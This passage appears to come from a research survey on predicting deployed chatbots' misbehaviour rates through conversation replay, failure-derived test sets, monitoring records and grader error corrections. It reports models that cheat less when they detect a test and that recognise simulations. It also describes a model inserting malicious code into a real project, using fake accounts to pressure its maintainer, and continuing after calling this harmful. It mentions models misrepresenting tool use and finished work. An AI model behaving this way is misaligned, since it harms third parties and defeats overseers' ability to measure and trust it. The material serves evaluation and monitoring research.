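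Predictions from replaying 100,000 WildChat prefixes were off by an average factor of 2.44 for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT prefixes. WildChat replay also picked the better-behaved of two models in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This is a decent result given that the chats were two to three years old and mostly very short. About two thirds had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Replay also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the behaviour was new with that model.

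The method did much worse on six categories linked to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, probably because WildChat contains few conversations in which a model uses tools or works through a long task. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors in these categories at about 37 times those in the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 times they give for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. It is therefore safer to rely on the finding that the method did worse on these categories than on the size of the gap.

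Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When the grader couldn't see this reasoning in the main study, the average error for misalignment rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The error grew more in some categories, and roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the evidence is often in the reasoning.

Public prefixes also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag any misaligned reply. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know whether everyday chats reveal something that carries over to high stakes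 or whether Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday failings too. The agreement would be much less reassuring in the second case. They also note that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models.

### Can the model tell that it is a test?

Models can often recognise a test, an ability known as *evaluation awareness*, and some behave differently when they do. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was told that its task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, its rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audits of the related Claude Mythos 5.2 linked the model's awareness of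 being tested to a choice it made in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5.

Tests can make models look less safe than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models all did worse in agent safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results significantly, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. A developer therefore can't correct for test recognition by assuming that it always hides misbehaviour.

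Replayed conversations give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, because real people wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They asked the model to classify conversations as tests or real use, searched its reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test, and searched separately for any thoughts about how it was being overseen or graded.

| Sign of test recognition | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
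|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

These figures come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues conversations in which a different model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect the mismatch.

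In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google read real coding conversations involving each of the six and judge whether they came from a test. The identity of the model that wrote the assistant's side explained 11.25% of the variation in the scores, although it should not have mattered because all of the conversations were real. Every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the most realistic.

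The researchers then had each judge replace the last one, three, five or nine messages with its own before judging. The original model's identity still explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variation, and replacing more messages did not steadily reduce this share. The original model therefore still influences the results when its conversations are replayed.

Li and colleagues also cut conversations down to the user's first message and one reply. The original model's identity explained 2.8% of the variation when they kept its reply, and 1.0% when the judge wrote its own. This suggests that those traces come mostly from the model's writing style and less from what its users asked for. Replaying a longer conversation keeps all of the old model's earlier replies, and its style with them.

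Li and colleagues' finding doesn't contradict the OpenAI result. They compared models from three companies, whose styles probably differ more than those of successive GPT versions, and they replayed the coding sessions without working tools. They measured how much a conversation looked like a test, but not whether misbehaviour changed as a result. They advise using conversations from the same model family, which OpenAI already does. The finding is more worrying for an outside auditor who has a Claude or Gemini model continue WildChat conversations that GPT-4 began.

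### When users would have reacted differently

Replay stops after one reply, so it leaves out what the user would have done next. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a dispute with their landlord. The old model answers briefly, and 20 of them then ask for a draft legal complaint. The new model ends each answer by offering to write one, and 600 people accept. If the new model invents a court ruling in 5% of drafts but never in its first answers, replaying the old conversations would produce about one invented ruling, while the new model's own conversations would contain about 30.

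When replayed on the old model's 1,020 prefixes, the new model invents about one ruling (0.1%). In real use, it invents about 30 in 1,600 replies (1.9%). The forecast is 19 times too low, even though every replayed reply was a fair sample of the new model's behaviour. The grader would probably see nothing wrong with the offer that caused the problem.

The error can also go the other way. If the old model agreed to a violent role-play that the new one would have refused at the start, replay makes the new model continue a scene it would never have entered.

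The error split gives some idea of how much users' reactions to a new model matter. The prefixes behind r(5.4 → 5.4) come from conversations with GPT-5.4, so they already include users' reactions to it. If GPT-5.2's prefixes had been used instead, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, which also includes the effect of ordinary changes in what people used ChatGPT for. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement. Users' reactions therefore seem to be a moderate problem for two neighbouring versions of a chatbot.

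We have less reason to trust replay when a new model can do something the old one couldn't. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that replay would still predict behaviour in that case. Users may also word their requests differently for a more capable model, as they did in the image-generator experiment by Jahani and colleagues, and old prompts wouldn't reflect that change.

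Long tasks are a particular concern because some harms build up over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in new ways that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use.

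## What do tests built from an earlier model's failures measure?

Developers often turn a deployed model's failures into tests for its successors, as OpenAI did after pausing its long-running model. Such a test set takes little compute to run and contains far more hard cases than a random sample of the same size. But each prompt was included because one model failed on it once, which makes the scores hard to interpret.

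### Why an unchanged model seems to improve

Suppose the old model answers 100,000 prompts. Its replies vary from one attempt to the next, so each prompt has some chance of producing a failure. That chance is 1% for the 90% of prompts where the model is robust and 20% for the 10% where it is weak. The model will fail on about 900 prompts from the first group and 2,000 from the second, an overall rate of 2.9%. The developer keeps those 2,900 prompts as a test.

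If the same model now takes the test, it will fail on about 9 of the 900 robust prompts and 400 of the 2,000 weak ones, for a total of 409 out of 2,900, or 14%. The model hasn't changed, but it now passes 86% of a set built entirely from its failures. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme result to be less extreme when measured again. It happens here because some of the original failures were bad luck, and even the weak prompts usually get a safe reply.

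The size of the drop depends on how much the prompts differ. If m is the average failure probability across all prompts and v is the variance of that probability, the expected failure rate on the rerun is

m + v/m.

In the example, this is 2.9% + 11.2%. If every prompt were equally risky, v would be zero and the kept prompts would be no harder than any others. If each prompt either always failed or never did, the rerun rate would be 100%.

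Keeping only the failed prompts raises the share of weak prompts from 10% in the original set to 69% in the test. But if the old model answered all 100,000 prompts again, about 86% of its failures would be on prompts it passed the first time, which the test leaves out.

### Checking faults, comparing versions and estimating rates

A test set for known faults needs several attempts per prompt, though it doesn't have to resemble real use. If a fault appears in 20% of replies, a single attempt will miss it 80% of the time, and it takes 14 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Repeated attempts also help separate lasting weaknesses from flukes. If the developer runs the old model 20 more times on each of the 2,900 prompts and keeps those with at least two further failures, about 93% of the weak prompts will remain but only 2% of the robust ones.

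If the new model passes, those prompts no longer work, but others may, as in the comparison of Gemma generations. A pass is even weaker evidence of safety if the developer trained the new model on the same prompts.

Comparing versions requires a test set that is equally hard on both models. Rerunning the old model gives a fairer baseline than its original 100% failure rate, but the prompts still come from the old model's weak spots. The table continues the example with new models whose weak prompts are either the same as the old model's or unrelated to them.

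| Model | Fails on the kept prompts | Fails on all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, run again | 14.1% | 2.9% |
| New model with the same weak prompts, failing twice as often | 28.2% | 5.8% |
| New model with different weak prompts, failing as often | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| New model with different weak prompts, failing twice as often | 5.8% | 5.8% |

The last model fails twice as often as the old one in real use, but less than half as often on the test.

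The developer can't estimate a real-world failure rate from the test score without knowing how the kept prompts relate to ordinary traffic. Suppose another model never fails on 99% of prompts and fails 14.1% of the time on the rest. It would also score 14.1% when rerun on its own failures, but its overall failure rate would be 0.14%, about a twentieth of the old model's.

### When one model filters the test

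The disadvantage to the model that supplied the failures appeared in language tests several years ago. As standard tests became too easy for models, some researchers made harder ones by *adversarial filtering*, which removes the questions that are easy for a chosen model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tried 18 models as filters, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa. For each one, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the questions, removed the questions that most classifiers got right, and repeated the process until each round removed few questions.

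The filtered tests were harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. No model scored above 45% on the version filtered with the strongest model, where guessing would score about 33%. The scores were so close together that a few questions could move a model several places in the ranking, and the ranking changed with the choice of filter.

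Models did especially badly when they shared a pretrained base with the filter. All of them dropped several places in the ranking except the weakest, which were already near the bottom. Bad luck in a single training run probably doesn't explain this, because the researchers trained the tested models separately from the filters. Each tested model probably shared weaknesses with the filter, as in the table's example of a new model with the same weak prompts.

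Filtering also selected a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so comparisons between models depended heavily on the questions with the most doubtful answers. Tests built from safety failures could have the same problem, since graders are more likely to mislabel a borderline reply as harmful than an obviously safe one. Phang and colleagues suggested filtering with several models at once to spread the disadvantage among them, but noted that this would not remove the excess of disputed questions.

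These were tests of language understanding, and the models were far weaker than today's. A more recent security benchmark offers a partial comparison. In *AUTOBAXBUILDER*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 40 tasks that test whether models produce secure code for web applications. GPT-5 and three other models supplied trial solutions for checking the tests. The benchmark reproduced the performance trends of an earlier one written by experts, so a model can help write a test without distorting the results. But the researchers controlled difficulty mainly through application size, and did not select tasks because a particular model had failed on them.

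### OpenAI's Challenging Prompts

Challenging Prompts are closer to a test built from an earlier model's failures, because they come from real conversations in which OpenAI's models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared them with replay as a forecasting method, and published the Challenging Prompts scores alongside the rates in real use. In several categories, the scores and the rates moved in opposite directions.

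| Release | Category | Fails on Challenging Prompts | Real rate per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Violent wrongdoing | 1.8% → 4.1% | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4% → 16.3% | 31.0 → 23.6 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Sexual content | 5.4% → 6.6% | 69.4 → 53.0 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 6.6% → 3.9% | 53.0 → 88.7 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Violent wrongdoing | 4.1% → 2.1% | 19.7 → 24.9 |
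| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 |

In two further reversals, the real rate barely changed. For violent wrongdoing, the test indicated the wrong direction of change at all three releases. The fall in the real rate from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is unlikely to be due to chance, since it corresponds to a drop from about 70 flagged replies to 39 in samples of similar size. The rise at the next release could be due to chance.

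Unlike the real rates, the scores also moved together. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, they got worse in all eight categories that had any test failures, while the real rates rose in four and fell in the other four. All eight scores improved at the next release. Perhaps the test mostly measures how a model handles difficult requests in general, while the real rates also depend on milder requests, which are much more common. Another possibility is that many of the prompts came from GPT-5.1's own failures, which would put it at the same disadvantage as a filter model.

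No fixed factor converts a test score into a real-world rate either. GPT-5.4's failure rate on violence prompts was about 1,200 times the rate at which it produced such content in real use, but for sexual content the factor was about 60. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the failure rate on prompts for non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to zero, while the rate in real use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

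To turn the scores into forecasts for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fitted a separate line for each category to the results of the three earlier models:

log(real rate) = α log(test failure rate) + β.

For violent wrongdoing, the published figures give an α of about −0.6, so a model that failed on twice as many test prompts would get a forecast about a third lower. A line with two parameters fitted to only three earlier models can easily reflect a pattern that won't hold for later models.

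### Replaying a serious incident

Developers and outside testers sometimes build a test from a single failure. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

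In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this attack, the most severe behaviour in the incident. They summarised the run up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, then had Mythos 5 and other models continue from the summary. A simulator supplied the results of the models' actions, so nothing reached the internet. They also edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

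Mythos 5 attacked again in every sample, even after 16 such edits, so the attack was clearly not a fluke by that point in the run. But only 21% of the original runs had involved unsanctioned actions of any kind. Because the replay starts with an attack already under way, it measures whether a model will abandon the attack, not how often the model would begin one.

Asking Mythos 5 about the attack gave a much more reassuring result than letting it act. After about four edits, it usually answered that attacking would be harmful and out of scope, but it went on attacking when it resumed the task. Someone who had turned the incident into a set of questions might have concluded that a little more information would fix the problem.

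Several other models, including the newer Mythos 5.1, also attacked frequently, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly be because it was more aware that it might be in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. In a different set of simulations, AISI found that Astra carried out this kind of attack more often than earlier OpenAI models.

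A lower repeat rate is therefore weak evidence that a new model is safer in general. The model may be less willing to attack, but it may also have noticed the simulation or distrusted a plan that another model wrote. More replays of the same incident would not settle this. If a model made no attacks in 25 replays, the developer could be 95% confident that its attack rate from that starting point was below about 11%, but would learn little about other situations. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models on 100 varied scenarios they had built, which gives much broader evidence.

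They recommend treating an attack in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model's reasoning mentions that the setting is simulated. The absence of attacks deserves less weight. In a September 2026 update to Astra's system card, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable across settings.

### Repairing a failure-based test

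The simplest fix is to run the old model again on the kept prompts, with the same settings and grader as the new model. In the invented example, this lowers the old model's baseline from 100% to 14%. The developer should then exclude the replies used to select the prompts. If there are ten old replies to each prompt, the developer can select prompts using the first five and score the old model on the last five. Likewise, after finding the worst category in one half of the data, the developer can estimate its failure rate from the other half.

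Generating new replies doesn't remove the disadvantage to the model whose failures were used to choose the prompts. To treat both versions alike, a developer could run them on the same random prompts, keep every prompt on which either one failed, and score both on new replies. The difference between their scores may still not match the difference in real use.

To estimate a real-world failure rate, the developer needs to record each prompt's chance of entering the set, called its *inclusion probability*. Suppose the developer keeps all 2,900 failures from the example and a random 2% of the 97,100 passes, or 1,942 prompts. Each old failure then counts once and each sampled pass counts 50 times. An unchanged model would fail on about 409 of the old failures and 50 of the sampled passes. The weighted total is 409 + 50 × 50, or about 2,900 failures per 100,000 prompts, which is the correct rate.

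This estimate has a standard error of 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for a purely random set of the same size. The mixed set has the larger error because most new failures fall on prompts that the old model passed, and each of those failures counts 50 times. A developer who only wanted to estimate the rate would do best to sample old failures about twice as densely as old passes. Keeping all the old failures makes sense if the developer also wants to check known faults.

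Uneven sampling helps more when failures are rare and easier to predict. Williams and colleagues suggest it for severe failures that an ordinary sample would probably miss. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 goes wrong, and a screening program places 90% of these failures in the riskiest 1% of traffic. A random sample of 200,000 conversations would contain about two failures and give an estimate with a standard error of 0.71 per 100,000. Taking half the sample from the riskiest 1% and weighting the results would reduce the standard error to 0.33. But nine times out of ten, the half from the remaining traffic would contain no failures, so the estimate would leave out the failures the program had missed.

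Many existing sets have no inclusion probabilities, because testers added prompts whenever they noticed a problem. Reweighting can't correct the scores from these sets, so the developer has to measure the failure rate on a separate random sample of ordinary traffic and report it alongside the test score. At GPT-5's real rate of violent wrongdoing, 200,000 random prompts would contain about 70 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 23%.

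## What do monitoring records miss or mismeasure?

Most developers already have months of records in which an automatic monitor scanned the old model's conversations and reviewers checked the ones it flagged. Using these records takes less work than labeling a random sample of ordinary traffic, but they leave out any violations that the monitor missed. The monitor's accuracy may also change when the developer runs it on the new model, so the two versions' flag rates may not be comparable.

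### The conversations nobody reviewed

Suppose the old model had 1,000,000 conversations in a month. The monitor flagged 10,000 of them, and reviewers judged 2,000 of those to be violations of the developer's rules. Nobody reviewed the other 990,000, so the total number of violations could be anywhere from 2,000, if none of them broke the rules, to 992,000, if all of them did. The upper figure is absurd, but the record doesn't rule it out. Narrowing the range requires labeling some of the unflagged conversations or assuming something about how many violations the monitor misses.

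Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their main example. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if a judge releases that defendant, and judges don't release people at random. Medical researchers recognized a similar problem earlier, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on "verification bias". Doctors tend to order the definitive test for patients who already look ill, so those patients give a distorted picture of how accurate a cheaper test is. The distortion is extreme in the monitoring example because every known violation is one that the monitor flagged. A developer who used only the reviewed cases would conclude that the monitor catches 100% of violations.

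Reweighting the reviewed cases doesn't help, because it requires every case to have had some chance of review. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this rarely holds when people make the decisions, since they always decide the same way on cases that look clear to them. Similarly, a monitor with a fixed cut-off never sends conversations that score below it for review. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets a single estimate only by assuming that every kind of case had some chance of a label and that the recorded facts account for which cases received one. Without those assumptions, it reports bounds. The second assumption would fail if, for example, reviewers also opened conversations because of unlogged customer complaints.

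### When the monitor blocks the response

Some monitors block a response or stop an agent's command before it runs. The record then shows what the model tried to do, but not what would have happened otherwise.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem while consulting for a company that made small loans. The company wanted to know whether an AI system would decide applications better than loan officers had. Repayment records showed who was right when the officers had approved a loan that the system would have refused, but there were no records for applications that the officers had refused and the system would have approved, because those loans were never made.

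A safety monitor's records have the same one-sided gap. Suppose the old monitor blocked 10,000 requests, and a proposed replacement would block only 6,000 of them. Any number of the other 4,000, from none to all, could have led to harm, so estimates of the replacement's harmful outcomes span a range of 4,000. D'Amour explains a proof by Ben-Michael and colleagues that, with data from one system, no method can narrow this range without further assumptions. A stricter replacement wouldn't have this problem, because the old monitor already allowed everything the new one would allow.

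Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judges. An algorithm then picks the riskiest of them to detain until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge, and the analyst compares the outcomes. The comparison is fair if the judges received similar cases, but the method can't evaluate a rule more lenient than the most lenient judge.

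A developer that has randomly assigned traffic to two monitors can narrow the range of possible harmful outcomes somewhat. Suppose a new monitor would allow 10,000 risky requests. A strict old monitor would have allowed 6,000 of them, with 5,900 harmless outcomes and 100 harmful ones, and a looser one would have allowed 7,000, with 5,500 harmless and 1,500 harmful. Because the outcomes of blocked requests are unknown, the strict monitor's record gives a range of 100 to 4,100 harmful outcomes for all 10,000 requests, and the looser monitor's record gives a range of 1,500 to 4,500. Both ranges must contain the true number, so it lies between 1,500 and 4,100.

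With human decision-makers, the analysis has to stop there, because nobody can know how the second loan officer would have decided the first one's cases. But developers can rerun an automatic monitor on any stored request. If 8,500 of the 10,000 requests would have been allowed by at least one of the two old monitors, developers can use the random assignment to work out the rate of harm for all 8,500, and the rate is unknown only for the other 1,500.

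These calculations assume that a decision about one request doesn't affect the outcome of another. That is doubtful for a chatbot, because a user whose request is blocked may reword it and try again.

### Updating a monitor on outcomes it has changed

A monitor that blocks nothing can still distort the record if people act on its warnings. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. Doctors see from the score that a drug raises the risk, so they take patients off it and admissions fall. If analysts then fit a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and later outcomes, the drug looks safer than it is. Similarly, after a successful flu vaccination campaign, the risk of flu can look too low to justify another campaign.

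Suppose one type of request leads to harm 20% of the time if nobody intervenes. The first monitor correctly gives these requests a risk score of 20%, and staff respond by intervening often enough to prevent 80% of the harm. The log then shows harm in 4% of these requests. A second monitor trained on that log gives them a score of 4%, which is accurate only as long as staff keep responding to the first monitor. When the second monitor replaces the first, staff intervene less and the rate of harm rises again.

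If the share of harm that staff prevent is always four times the score, successive monitors will give scores of 20%, 4%, 16.8%, 6.6% and so on, eventually settling at about 11.1%. That final score accurately describes the risk that remains after staff have reacted to it, but the original 20% risk no longer appears. If staff react more strongly and prevent a share equal to five times the score, the scores alternate between 20% and 0% forever. Liley and colleagues prove that such oscillation occurs whenever the reaction is strong enough. In this example, it starts when each extra percentage point of score prevents a full percentage point of harm.

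Liley and colleagues' proof assumes that each new score fits the latest data perfectly, ignores earlier periods and has no record of the interventions. A developer who logs every intervention should be able to avoid the worst of this. They also show that a better-fitting method can appear to perform worse once interventions have changed the outcomes, so an organisation might keep an inferior score.

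One of their remedies is a hold-out group, a set of cases in which nobody acts on the score. For dangerous requests, this would mean knowingly letting some through. A chatbot developer can more safely generate the blocked reply and show it only to reviewers. Reviewers can then judge whether the reply would have been harmful, but not what the user would have done with it.

### Auditing a random sample

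The developer in the first example can learn a lot from a fairly small audit. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations, chosen at random, and find two violations. The estimated number of missed violations is

2 / 2,000 × 990,000 = 990,

with a 95% confidence interval from about 120 to 3,570. Adding the 2,000 known violations gives a total of about 2,990, with a range of 2,120 to 5,570. The range was 990,000 wide before the audit and is now about 3,450 wide.

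The audit also gives the first sound estimate of the monitor's *sensitivity*, the share of violations it flags. The estimate is 2,000 / 2,990, or 67%, with a range from 36% to 94%. An audit ten times as large that found 20 violations would give the same estimate of 990 missed violations, but would narrow the interval to about 600 to 1,530. If the original audit had found no violations, the developer could be 95% confident only that the monitor had missed fewer than about 1,500.

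Like the repaired test set made from old failures, this estimate uses *inverse-probability weighting*, which weights each case by one divided by its chance of selection. Here a flagged conversation counts once and an audited one counts 495 times, so a reviewer's mistake in the audit counts 495 times too. If one of the two violations found in the audit turns out to be harmless, the estimate of missed violations falls by half, so it's worth having several people check each violation the audit finds.

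Reviewing a larger share of the riskier conversations can again make the estimate more precise. Suppose 40,000 of the unflagged conversations scored just below the monitor's cut-off, and these include 600 of the 990 missed violations. If reviewers read 400 of these and 1,600 of the rest, the weights are 100 and about 594. The standard error falls from about 700 to 540 with the same amount of reading. The improvement is limited because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 950,000 conversations that scored lower, which still need most of the reviews.

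### Adding cheap labels from a model

A developer can also have a language model label every conversation and use a few human labels to correct its mistakes. This is the idea behind Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues' *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which gives valid confidence intervals without any assumption about how good the model's labels are. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) presents a version with an adjustable weight λ:

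estimate = λ × (average model label on the cases without human labels) + average of (human label − λ × model label) on the cases with them.

Suppose a model flags 8.5% of 100,000 agent tasks. People label another 1,000 random tasks from the same traffic and find 60 violations. The model flags 80 of those tasks, including 50 of the 60 violations.

| Method | Estimated rate | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision without the model |
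|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 6.0% | 0.75 points | 1,000 |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 6.5% | 0.64 points | about 1,400 |
| Combined, λ = 0.6 | 6.3% | 0.54 points | about 1,950 |

The combined estimate is right on average for any value of λ fixed in advance, even though the model flags too many tasks. With a well-chosen λ, adding the model's labels doesn't make the estimate less precise. How much the labels improve precision depends on how closely the model agrees with people. If the model flagged tasks at random, the best λ would be zero, and the estimate would use only the human labels.

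*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) lets the model influence which cases people label. People mostly label cases where the model is unsure, and the estimate relies on the model's predictions where the model is confident. Each case contributes the model's prediction g, and if a person labelled the case as Y, it also contributes (Y − g)/π, where π was its chance of a human label. This has the same form as the doubly robust estimator, with 1/π as the weight. The confidence intervals remain valid because the developer chose the labelling probabilities and therefore knows them.

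The danger is that a model will be confidently wrong about a harmful conversation. If it gives that conversation only a 1 in 10,000 chance of human review and the conversation is selected anyway, it counts about 10,000 times. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) warns that active inference can be brittle when a model's estimates of its own uncertainty are noisy. The paper's remedy is to choose the labelling rule from a family of smooth rules, seeking the one with the lowest variance. It tests this method on medical images, social science data and proteins, so it is unclear how well the method works for rare safety violations. Most developers also track many kinds of violation at once, and *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) notes that dividing a limited labelling budget both within and between related tasks raises additional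 challenges.

All of these methods need human labels from the population being estimated. Xiang and colleagues show that if the human labels come from the old model's output and the unlabelled cases from the new model's, the prediction-powered estimate is biased unless the judge's average error is the same for both models. Suppose the judge's estimate is 2 points too high for the old model and 1 point too low for the new one. If the new model's true rate is 6%, the judge's estimate is 5%. Subtracting the 2-point correction learned from the old model gives a final estimate of 3%, half the true rate, and the confidence interval around it would be narrow.

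### Correcting a flag rate for the detector's errors

The same problem affects any comparison between the old and new models' flag rates. How much a flag rate reveals depends on the detector's sensitivity (Se) and on its *specificity* (Sp), the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. If p is the true rate of violations, the flag rate is

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p).

The first part is the violations that the detector catches, and the second is false alarms. Solving for p gives

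p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation for language-model judges and credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The table shows what a 1% flag rate means under different error rates.

| Sensitivity | True rate if specificity is 99.9% | True rate if specificity is 99.5% | True rate if specificity is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
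| 90% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 45% | 2.0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0% |

A model's flag rate can fall while its true violation rate rises, if the detector catches a smaller share of the new model's violations. Suppose a detector with 99.9% specificity flags 1.5% of the old model's conversations and 1% of the new model's. If it catches 90% of violations in both, the true violation rates are about 1.6% for the old model and 1.0% for the new one. If it catches 90% of the old model's violations but only 45% of the new model's, the new model's true rate is about 2.0%, which is higher than the old model's.

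When violations are rare, specificity matters at least as much as sensitivity. A drop in specificity from 99.9% to 99% is enough for false alarms to account for every flag.

Developers don't know either error rate exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both from a calibration set, a set of human-labeled cases, and including their uncertainty in the confidence interval. Suppose the detector flags 45 of the 50 violations in the calibration set and one of the 1,000 harmless conversations. If it flags 1% of monitored conversations, the uncertainty in sensitivity alone would put the true violation rate between 0.93% and 1.15%, and the uncertainty in specificity alone would put it between 0.5% and 1.1%. The second range is wider, so this developer should collect more harmless examples first. The paper proposes a way to divide the calibration labels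 between the two groups that makes the interval as short as possible.

*AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian leanings in language models, applies the same correction. It measures the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test tasks and the human-labelled calibration data together and recalculating the corrected rate each time, so the spread of the results reflects both sources of error.

Calibration errors matter more when the detector is weak, because the formula divides by Se + Sp − 1. In the example, this divisor falls from 0.899 to 0.449 when sensitivity drops to 45%, so the same error in specificity changes the estimate by about twice as much. Fiedler shows that sharing one calibration across several models can cause severe bias when the judge is weak. The calibration set for a new model should therefore contain that model's own output.

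For very insensitive detectors, the correction shows little more than that the reported rate is unreliable. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language-model judge that checked automated agents handling customers' transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. At that sensitivity, a reported defect rate of 10% would imply a true rate between 29% and 56%, depending on the assumed specificity. In one deployment the judge reported no defects, and the formula can't recover a positive rate from zero flags. With a specificity of 90%, the flags behind a 10% rate could all be false alarms, so the paper goes slightly too far in concluding that any rate reported by such a judge is an undercount.

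### How well graders carry over to newer models

Developers often keep a detector unchanged so that they can compare results across versions, as Williams and colleagues did with their grader. But a fixed grader can be less accurate on a new model's replies than on an earlier model's.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to compare two answers to the same question, one correct and one incorrect, both written by the same model. They trained some judges on answers from older, weaker models such as Gemma 2 and Qwen2, and others on answers from newer, stronger ones such as Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. A judge got credit only if it picked the correct answer whichever order the two answers appeared in, so random guessing would score about 25%.

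Every judge trained on older models' answers did worse on newer models' answers. On DeepScaleR, a set of competition math problems, nine judges lost between 0.9 and 6.2 percentage points. The most accurate judge, built on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, lost the most, falling from 71.4% to 65.2%. On MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge in many subjects, six judges lost between 0.1 and 1.8 points.

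Part of the loss arises because newer models' mistakes are harder to spot. Even without training as a judge, the same Mistral model scored 2.7 points lower on the newer answers than on older ones. But training the judge on newer answers raised its score on them from 65.2% to 71.1%, so much of the loss was avoidable.

The Mistral judge did even worse when the questions were also new. It scored 76.9% on older models' answers to questions it had seen in training, but 65.2% on newer models' answers to new questions. A developer who had tested the judge only on the first set would have overestimated its performance on the second by nearly 12 points.

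Retraining the judge breaks the comparison with old results. The retrained Mistral judge scored 68.5% on the older models' answers, where its predecessor had scored 71.4%. The developer therefore has to grade both versions again with the new judge and measure its error rates on each. (These judges assessed whether answers were correct. The drop for harmful replies could be larger or smaller.)

### How well probes carry over to newer models

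An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's internal numerical states as input instead of its text. Probes take little compute to run, but they depend on how one model represents information, which an update can change.

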